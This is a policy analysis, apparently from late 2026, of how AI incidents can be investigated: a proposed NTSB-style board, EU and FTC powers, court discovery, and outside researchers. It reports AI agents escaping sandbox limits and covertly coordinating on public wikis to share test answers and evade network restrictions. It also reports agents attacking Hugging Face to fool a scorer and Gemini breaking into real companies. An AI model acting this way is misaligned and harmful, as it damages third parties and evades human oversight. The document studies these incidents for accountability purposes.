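The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that it has not passed by then. Lawmakers' interest is likely to continue. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reported that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on AI safety were Republicans. The group plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief lawmakers after security incidents. These briefings would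 be useful, but they would still depend on what the developer chose to disclose.

At a House hearing on 2 December, Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January, while Republicans and industry groups wanted agencies to make more use of existing law. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) quotes Representative Eric Burlison's warning that a regulation could take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology would look entirely different. This is a serious objection to detailed technical rules but a much weaker one to an investigation board, because the law has to define only what the board may examine and how, leaving the technical questions to the investigators.

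Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the non-profit Abundance Institute, told the same hearing that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents "trace back to human decisions". People had designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs. Chilson used this to argue for holding operators responsible under existing law. It is also a good argument for an investigation board, because someone has to establish which decisions mattered.

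A board would also need a way to learn of incidents. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an agent can escape and return without leaving damage that outsiders can see. A US board with subpoena power but no right to prompt notification might have heard of the Medicare breach only when Australia's prime minister announced it, at least six weeks after OpenAI had documented it. To keep the board's caseload manageable, the law could follow the NTSB model, requiring the board to investigate the worst incidents and letting it choose informative cases from the rest.

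### Influence and expertise

Under the party system, the company under investigation takes part in the investigation. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study the NTSB commissioned from the research organisation RAND, warned that parties' conflicts of interest could affect investigations and urged the board to seek more independent expertise. The danger is probably greater in AI, because an aviation investigator can hire a retired engineer or consult a rival manufacturer, whereas much of what matters about an unreleased model is known only to the people who trained it.

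The NTSB has some protection against this. In 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in California because the company had published information about the case without approval. The investigation continued, and Tesla still had to answer the board's requests. METR and Redwood could not have removed OpenAI from an investigation held in its offices.

An AI board could also include parties with opposing interests in its investigations. If it had investigated the July attack, Hugging Face's engineers could have worked beside OpenAI's and compared the two companies' logs. Having a knowledgeable victim in the same group would have made it harder for OpenAI to steer the investigation. The board would still need enough expertise of its own to challenge the developer when an incident has no outside victim.

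That expertise is scarce and expensive. Federal salary limits are far below what leading AI researchers can earn at a developer, and investigators who hope to work for a developer later may be reluctant to criticise it. The board would probably need an exemption from normal pay rules and a ban on staff joining a company soon after investigating it, though the ban would make recruitment harder.

A board need not be prohibitively expensive. Employing 50 specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $25 million a year, less than a fifth of the NTSB's budget of roughly $140 million. The board would also have to pay for computing, because it could not rely on the developer's credits and models as the August investigators did. But those investigators showed that a small staff with AI tools can examine a very large number of transcripts.

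### Judging a company without settled standards

An air accident investigator can compare a failed part with a certified design, and a pilot's actions with a checklist. AI developers have few agreed standards of this kind. Representative Jim Langevin raised a related problem when Biden proposed the CSRB. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reports that he doubted whether the NTSB model would work in the unregulated field of cybersecurity, and preferred to analyse aggregated data.

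The Tempe case answers much of this objection. There were no federal technical standards for automated driving software in 2018 either, but the NTSB still found that Uber had left its operators largely unsupervised and had relied on them to prevent crashes that its software was not designed to prevent. It judged Uber against ordinary principles of safety management and the risks the company should have recognised. The CSRB similarly compared Microsoft's handling of keys with the practices of other cloud companies.

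An AI board could start the same way. It could ask whether OpenAI's responders had the information they needed on 27 June, who had the authority to stop the test, and whether other developers would have kept it running. It could also judge incidents that happened after the federal guidance of October 2026 was published against that guidance. The board could do all this without a complete scientific theory of why models misbehave.

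The objection is stronger for the model's own behaviour. Uber's engineers had written the one-second delay into the software, so investigators could find it and Uber could remove it. Nobody wrote an instruction for OpenAI's agents to attack another company to fool an automated scorer. If training produced that tendency, investigators may need experiments to find out how, and may end up with several plausible explanations, in which case a board should say so. The NTSB allows for uncertainty by naming a *probable* cause, but an AI board might need to leave the cause undetermined more often.

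Legal powers cannot produce evidence that does not exist. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB asked Boeing for the records of the factory work on that panel. Boeing could not produce them and said it believed nobody had created them. It had also overwritten the security footage. An AI board would have the same problem if a developer had not kept transcripts or had deleted the relevant version of a model.

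### Political control and unpublished reports

A statute would make an AI board harder to abolish than the CSRB, but it would not shield it from politics. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed eliminating the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents under a 1990 law, but Congress kept funding it. Vacancies still left the board with only one member for more than a year from 2020. The White House also removed the NTSB's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and he challenged the decision in court.

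The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, but Congress separated it completely in a 1974 law because it might need to criticise the department. An AI board could face the same conflict, since federal agencies buy AI systems, test them and set policy for their developers. Markey's board would coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes NIST. That would not give the secretary control of the board, but the law would need to state that the secretary cannot block a case or edit a report. Fixed terms, a guaranteed budget and a minimum number of sitting members would also make it harder to weaken the board quietly.

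Even a well-protected board may fail to publish. The international rules for air accident investigations, known as Annex 13, generally require a final report within a year. *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2026) quotes an official of the airlines' trade association as saying that only about half of these investigations lead to a published final report. China has still not published one on a China Eastern crash in 2022. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, says the usual reason is a shortage of qualified staff, and that some cases are sensitive because investigators suspect someone crashed the plane deliberately.

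Both problems would affect AI, because qualified staff are scarce and a report on an agent's hacking methods could help criminals or reveal national security secrets. But a particular board can still publish its findings even if many countries fall short. The NTSB regularly publishes critical reports, and Congress could set deadlines for an AI board's preliminary and final reports. If the board had to withhold something, it could publish its conclusions and describe the type of information it removed.

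Companies would also object to the release of trade secrets. METR had to accept Anthropic's redactions of its October assessment, but section 1114 of Title 49 lets the NTSB publish a trade secret when this is necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the company notice and a chance to comment. An AI board with the same power could hear a developer's reasons for redacting a passage about training, then decide for itself whether to publish it.

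Annex 13 also covers investigations that involve several countries, which a purely American board would not resolve. The country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where companies designed and built the plane can send representatives. Under a similar agreement for AI, Australia could have led an investigation of the Medicare breach while a US board used its powers to obtain evidence from OpenAI. No such agreement exists, so Australia would depend on what a US board or OpenAI chose to share.

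## Regulators, legislatures and courts that can compel evidence

While Congress considers an investigation board, regulators, legislatures and courts can already force a developer to hand over records. A company can make METR's investigators leave by asking them to, but if it ignores a subpoena, it may have to justify that to a judge. Lying in response to a subpoena can be a crime, which gives officials some reason to trust what they receive. These bodies also act separately, so a company that persuades one to drop a case may still have to answer to another.

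By early December 2026, the EU's AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had each formally questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the year's incidents, but neither agency had published findings. Two older cases show more clearly what compulsory powers can achieve. One involved the robotaxi company Cruise, which left the worst part of a crash out of its reports to regulators. In the other, The New York Times won access to 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

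### What the EU AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It usually starts with a request for information. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it request the technical documents that developers must keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act, without having to show that an incident has happened. A company's lawyers may answer, but the company remains responsible if they leave something out. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine for an incomplete or misleading answer is the same as for breaking the safety rules: 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

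If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office can also evaluate one of the most powerful models to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. It does not need to suspect the developer of breaking a rule, so this power is fairly close to an accident investigator's.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logs of the evaluators' activity, which could reveal to the company what they suspected. An EU evaluation could in principle include the infrastructure and the research model that METR and Redwood could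 not use in August, if the AI Act covers a model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Finding suitable evaluators may be harder. The European Commission can directly appoint members of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts that includes Hjalmar Wijk, the lead author of the August investigation. But it must consider whether an expert shares resources with a developer or has had a contract with one in the past year, and METR accepted computing credits from OpenAI. The developer can object to an expert on these grounds, which might make the experts who know this work best the easiest to challenge.

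The Office is also short of staff. Only 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, writing for the news agency Agence Europe. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A developer can slow the process by asking for more time. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under that act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

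The public may see little during that time, because the Commission must protect business secrets. But the company must justify each secrecy claim and describe what it wants to withhold, and the Commission can overrule the claim.

### The EU's questions about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Its detailed reasons are not public, but *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, which suggests the documents lacked this information.

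Other questions concerned the companies' general practices. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission had sent its first requests under the new powers by early September but, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), did not identify the recipients.

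In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating the two companies. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings and could open them that month or in January. But a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, as Stanciuc recounts.

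OpenAI's best defence is probably the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

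The act's text supports Scannell on the test itself, but it is less helpful to OpenAI on the company's wider duties, because developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Apollo Research, which studies the safety of advanced AI, also argues that the act can apply once a developer deploys a system internally. That argument would matter more for an agent doing a company's everyday work than for one taking a hacking test.

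The attack also ended before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so OpenAI could dispute any fine for what it did in July. It could not raise that objection to a fine for a misleading answer to the October questions.

The Commission is also examining an older incident from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report. Because the website was German, the Commission should find it easier to show an effect inside the EU.

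### Consumer protection agencies in the United States

The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, but has no general responsibility for AI safety. It can issue civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents, written answers and testimony.

On 14 October the FTC sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that it asked about security incidents and safeguards, and for marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials could matter a great deal, because if a company told customers that its models were secure while its own records showed repeated escapes, the FTC could call that deceptive. The FTC would find it much harder to build a consumer case around an agent that switched off its monitoring in an internal test that no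 customer heard about.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to say more, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The documents stay confidential during the investigation, and the public normally learns what the FTC found only if the agency files a complaint or announces a settlement.

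State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws, and California's attorney general can also enforce SB 53. Eight states sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. The lawsuit could reveal internal documents about safety decisions, but it does not concern agents that escape. States can also share the cost of an investigation, which helps because few could afford to analyse a developer's transcripts alone.

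### Congress, prosecutors and private lawsuits

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses for any legitimate legislative purpose, even if it does not suspect anyone of breaking the law. It can publish much of what it obtains. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the House transportation committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, its regulator and others. In its final report, 18 months after the inquiry began, the committee blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak federal oversight. A committee could investigate the unexplained decisions at OpenAI in the same way.

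Congressional committees depend on politics, because the majority party controls subpoenas and a committee's work can stop when control of the chamber changes. A company can also negotiate for months about what to hand over. Contempt of Congress is a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

Criminal prosecutors can obtain a grand jury subpoena or, with probable cause, a search warrant. A search lets investigators, rather than the company, choose which records to collect. Identifying a crime is harder. US computer crime law generally punishes people who intentionally access a system without permission, and OpenAI did not tell its agents to break into Hugging Face. Prosecutors would probably find it easier to charge a company that lied about an incident or destroyed records. Grand jury evidence stays secret unless it comes out in a case, so an investigation that ends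 without charges may tell the public nothing.

A private lawsuit can lead to discovery, in which each side must give the other documents and testimony relevant to the claims. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law lets the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data sue, so the non-profit may have trouble reaching discovery. Hugging Face would have a clearer claim, but a victim may prefer to settle privately.

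| Body | What it can demand | What it needs first | How a company can resist | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Documents, answers and access to models | A need to check compliance, or a serious risk to the EU | Dispute the act's reach; appeal against a fine | Little before a decision |
| FTC | Documents, answers and testimony | A possible unfair or deceptive practice | Ask to narrow the demand; make the FTC go to court | Complaints and settlements |
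| State attorneys general | Much the same, under state law | A possible breach of state law | Challenge the demand in court | Complaints and open court filings |
| Congressional committees | Documents and testimony | A legislative purpose and, usually, the majority's support | Negotiate, delay or risk contempt | Whatever the committee releases |
| Criminal prosecutors | Documents, testimony and, with a warrant, a search | A suspected crime | Challenge the subpoena; individuals can refuse to incriminate themselves | Usually nothing without charges |
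| Civil courts | Evidence relevant to the claims | A plaintiff with a viable case | Object to the burden; settle | Open filings and trial evidence |

### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

Australia had few legal tools when it learned of the Medicare breach in September. In December 2025 the government had decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead of the mandatory AI safeguards it had once proposed, and those laws suited the case badly. An organisation that holds personal data must notify people of a serious breach, so this duty would have applied to Services Australia and not to the company whose agent broke in. Australian computer crime law, like its US counterpart, mostly concerns people who know they lack permission.

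Prime Minister Anthony Albanese therefore responded mainly with public criticism, and OpenAI apologised. By November the government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age.

Parliament obtained the most useful evidence, the emails and text messages that a minister tabled at a senator's request. But the request applied to the government, so the public learned much more about the delay inside Services Australia than about OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. An Australian body would need OpenAI's internal messages to explain the company's delay, and most of them are presumably in the United States.

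### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise met regulators the next day, but nobody from the company mentioned the dragging. More than 100 employees already knew about it, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response. The firm concluded that staff had tried to play the full video without explaining it, but that a poor internet connection had probably stopped officials from seeing all of it. That does not explain why Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, also left out the dragging.

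California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that it heard about the rest from another government agency. The department asked for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October.

The fines came much later. A state utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million that September. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine to avoid a trial. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors, which owned Cruise, had spent more than $10 billion on the company. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage. It halted its driverless cars nationwide within days, its chief executive resigned the next month, and General Motors stopped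 funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

US regulators have no comparable leverage over AI developers, which do not need a permit to train or test a model. The EU comes closer because the Commission can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and in urgent cases it can act before opening formal proceedings.

### Knowing what to ask for

The Cruise case is encouraging because the Department of Motor Vehicles needed only one request to get the missing part of the video once another agency had described it. But officials already knew that a crash had happened and had already asked to see the video. An official investigating an AI agent may not know that the important record exists.

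OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR and Redwood shows how an honest reply to a reasonable request could mislead. A regulator who had demanded "all transcripts related to the attack" in July might have received a similarly skewed sample, and OpenAI could truthfully have said it had complied. The regulator would have had to know about the message board to ask for the larger set, which included agents that stayed out of the attack.

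Outsiders can sometimes prove that a company has a record it says it cannot find. After a Tesla using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a woman in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have key data from the crash. Their expert examined the car's computer and found that the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes. In August 2025 a jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Those plaintiffs could examine the car, whereas victims of an AI agent have their own server logs but usually nothing that could show which files the developer has kept.

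Regulators can partly work around this problem. A broad demand, such as the FTC's 50-page one, is more likely to cover a record the regulator doesn't know about, though it also gives the company more to dispute. Testimony helps because an official can follow up on an unexpected answer. The EU's fines for incomplete answers give the company a reason to volunteer relevant information.

None of these methods works until the regulator hears of an incident. The EU and FTC inquiries both followed public disclosures. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, linked the FTC's probe to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. The EU's Scientific Panel warned in October that many incidents may still go unreported, according to Euronews. If developers stopped disclosing, regulators could still send routine requests to all of them, and the AI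 Office has the power to do this. Asking a company about every escape since January would at least force it to answer or risk a fine.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Civil courts can force an AI company to hand over a lot of data, but the process is slow. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train their models. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT logs to check how often the chatbot reproduced their work.

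In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The requirement to keep new logs ended that September.

The publishers first sought 120 million conversations, then accepted a sample of 20 million from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% were unrelated to the case. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million in November 2025. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, more than two years after the suit began. He noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, and thought that removing identifying details and limiting access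 protected users sufficiently.

The first order may be the more useful precedent for an incident investigation, because a judge made OpenAI stop deleting evidence months before anyone had settled who could read it. The later dispute shows that getting access through a court can be slow. The publishers spent roughly half a year fighting over a sample whose size both sides had accepted, whereas METR and Redwood received their transcripts within weeks.

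The privacy objection would be weaker for an internal test, because agents write most of the text, but it would still apply. OpenAI's agents had posted Hugging Face users' credentials on their message board. An incident with a product on sale could involve thousands of private conversations. Developers would probably object more on trade-secret grounds, since transcripts can reveal how they train and test their models.

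The public also learns very little from a court order of this kind. The publishers' lawyers and experts can study the conversations for the copyright case, but they can't publish them or search them for signs that ChatGPT has harmed anyone.

### Privilege, settlements and politics

Companies often ask lawyers to run an internal investigation, then argue that legal privilege protects the results, but courts sometimes disagree. After hackers stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, a judge ordered the bank to hand over an outside security firm's report because it would have commissioned a similar one anyway. The retailer Target had more success after its 2013 breach by running two separate investigations, one of them for its lawyers. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a developer could not hide transcripts or server logs by sending them to a lawyer. It could withhold what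 its engineers told the lawyers about why they let a test continue, so investigators would have to interview those engineers again.

A settlement can end a lawsuit before the evidence reaches the public. Cruise settled with the injured pedestrian for a reported $8 million to $12 million. In April 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled on confidential terms with the family of a driver who died in a 2018 crash in California. The causes of that crash were already public because the NTSB had published its own report four years earlier. States can also require disclosure when they settle, as Minnesota did in its 1998 agreement with the tobacco industry, which required companies to open tens of millions of pages of internal documents to the public.

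It is harder to compel evidence from foreign companies. The EU can threaten to keep a model out of its market, but a smaller country has less influence over a US developer. Australian authorities could ask a US court to help them obtain evidence from OpenAI, since US federal law allows this for foreign legal proceedings. This would help little with a Chinese developer that has no staff or assets in the United States. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

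Political pressure could distort an investigation in either direction. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which had publicly criticised Anthropic days before the FTC sent its demands. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company began pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) connects this with Anthropic's warning that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The evidence is mixed, because the FTC had sent OpenAI a similar demand for documents and said that people at other AI companies also had to testify. But even the suspicion of political motives can delay an investigation. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative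 media, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's criticism. An AI company that had quarrelled with the government could try the same argument.

Most of these bodies also look for someone to hold liable, which can leave the causes of an incident unexplained. In the Cruise case, prosecutors and regulators established that the company had filed false or incomplete reports. A consulting firm working for Cruise found why the car had pulled over instead of staying still, which was that its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. NHTSA obtained a recall within about five weeks, so enforcement and repair can happen together, but the recall required Cruise to know which software to change. If a model has learned in training to attack other companies' systems, the developer will not find out how to remove that behaviour by being fined for misleading customers. The EU's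 power to evaluate models comes closest to meeting that need, but the Commission has not yet announced using it on OpenAI.

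## Journalists, outside researchers, victims and insiders

A regulator can demand records only after it hears of an incident. In 2026, several warnings came from people with no official role. Researchers searching the web found thousands of messages from OpenAI's agents on an old German website. *The Wall Street Journal* found out about Google's Gemini break-ins, and Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers.

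Journalists, outside researchers, victims and insiders can start investigating while the developer is still silent. The developer can't end their access, choose which dates they examine or redact what they publish, so they are the hardest group to shut out if disclosure stops. But they depend on evidence that has got out of the company, which rarely includes an agent's reasoning or the decisions of the people in charge.

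### The message board on DseWiki

After the Hugging Face attack, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader turned AI researcher, began searching the public internet for other traces of agents. They started from a guess about how restricted agents might communicate. An agent doing web research may be allowed to read pages but not post on them. This restriction fails on some old websites, where requesting a specially written web address can change a page.

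Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, recounts that the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, which kinds of software have this weakness, and then asked for examples. One example it gave was a program for running early wikis. DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers, uses software of this kind. It had received only about 20 edits in the decade before the agents arrived.

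Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters that the pair found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site in late August. The pair and two colleagues, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published their findings on 4 September. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts, most on DseWiki. The team reconstructed deleted pages and tried to remove personal information, then put the data online.

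The posts showed that the agents had to look up answers to a timed series of questions, usually five, with waiting periods in between. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around OpenAI's network restrictions. They first posted there on 24 May, and activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. Agents also tried to exploit flaws in the wiki. An outside security researcher called this attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

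It was harder to show whose agents they were. About half had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26", but anyone can choose such a name. Much of the activity came through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which has many customers besides OpenAI. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reasonably called this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

The visitor records were more persuasive. DseWiki publicly logs visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify their internet connections. Addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped the next day and returned only briefly in July. On 26 June, 33 OpenAI-linked addresses visited. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had found the message board and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own only after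 the report came out, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Willison called this denial "quite narrow", and it does not address whether officials already knew about the wiki.

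OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" on 5 September and said its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The company promised a framework for disclosing such events and published its first six cases under it 11 days later. The discovery probably hastened those disclosures.

### What the wiki could not show

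The researchers had only the agents' posts, whereas METR and Redwood could also read the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Von Arx's team could not tell whether the agents' task was part of training or testing. The wiki had not saved some short edits. It is also unclear how so many agents settled on the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look, but only OpenAI's records could confirm this.

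Those records would also show who at OpenAI knew, and when. The June visits suggest that someone there had seen the wiki more than two months before the public did, but an engineer could have visited it without telling senior staff. OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The European Commission would not say when it had received the company's report.

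The timing matters because members of Congress had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the company's reply of 31 August left out the wiki even though one question clearly covered it, and calls this a cover-up. The omission is hard to defend if the people who approved the reply knew about the wiki, but no outsider has shown that they did.

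Something must have led OpenAI's staff to visit the site in June, which suggests that The Next Web was wrong to argue that outsiders had found what no monitoring system had caught. The researchers' main contribution was therefore to tell the public. Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident at the time. Outside pressure might have made the company more cautious, but the tests had continued even after some of its staff watched agents use an internal message board in May.

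### Other people join the search

The public data let others extend the work. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had told an AI agent to search elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. Five days after the first report, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* compared the findings of six sets of investigators. Everyone they spoke to had counted more than ten additional sites, and Von Arx's group had counted 23. One of the sites was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008.

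This work was fast but uneven. Reuters could not verify every claim, and Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. Reports based on press coverage can add errors. For example, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, wrongly dates the episode to 2024.

AI tools help outsiders read large amounts of data, but they miss things. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tested AI models on the wiki data, and the best covered at most 51% of the findings the test looked for. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company, even when the testers altered the data to point to Anthropic, so the bias does not seem to favor only OpenAI. Investigators would do well to use models from several developers.

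### The Gemini break-ins

The Gemini case began with a hacking exercise in May. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, asked Gemini to retrieve information from a fictional company. The fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Gemini had internet access by mistake. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini guessed passwords to enter one system and used credentials from a public repository to enter two others.

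Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. Google contacted the affected companies but thought the hacks did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed the hacks on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* found out about them. A reporter who already knows about an incident can make it harder for a company to stay silent, because the story will appear whether or not the company comments.

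The newspaper could make Google acknowledge the hacks, but the public still relies on Google and Irregular for much of the account of what happened. Gemini reportedly stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, and *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) adds that it reportedly retrieved no information. The transcripts would be the best way to check both claims. Irregular also knew about the incidents, but its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that it waited to publish its findings until all the customers involved had commented publicly. A contractor with a commercial relationship to protect is therefore a poor substitute for an independent investigator.

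### Victims who examine their own logs

Hugging Face had much better evidence than the wiki researchers because the agents had attacked its own machines. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring connected several suspicious signals, and the company then used AI models to reconstruct the intruder's route from its logs.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers instead. Smaller victims may lack the equipment or staff to do the same.

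*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page technical timeline with OpenAI's much shorter account at the time. But Hugging Face's logs began when the agents reached its systems, and Willison (2026) noted that the public was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agents had left the sandbox. Hugging Face had also needed OpenAI to tell it whose agents they were.

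Victims can also search old logs once somebody tells them what to look for. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the results of its own search for OpenAI's agents. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. The foundation said only that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents.

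It helps when more than one organisation describes the same event, because readers can compare the accounts. For example, the research group Epoch AI and another organisation, Trajectory Labs, published paired accounts of agents probing Epoch's website.

| Incident | What outsiders established | What they needed the developer or its tester for |
|---|---|---|
| DseWiki | The agents' posts, the dates and the likely link to OpenAI | Confirmation, the agents' reasoning, and when OpenAI knew |
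| Gemini break-ins | That Google had an undisclosed incident | Proof of what the model did and why it stopped |
| Hugging Face attack | The route through the victim's systems and the damage | Whose agents they were, how they escaped and why they attacked |
| Wikimedia | Edits, failed attacks and unusual traffic | Confirmation of who ran the agents, and what their task was |

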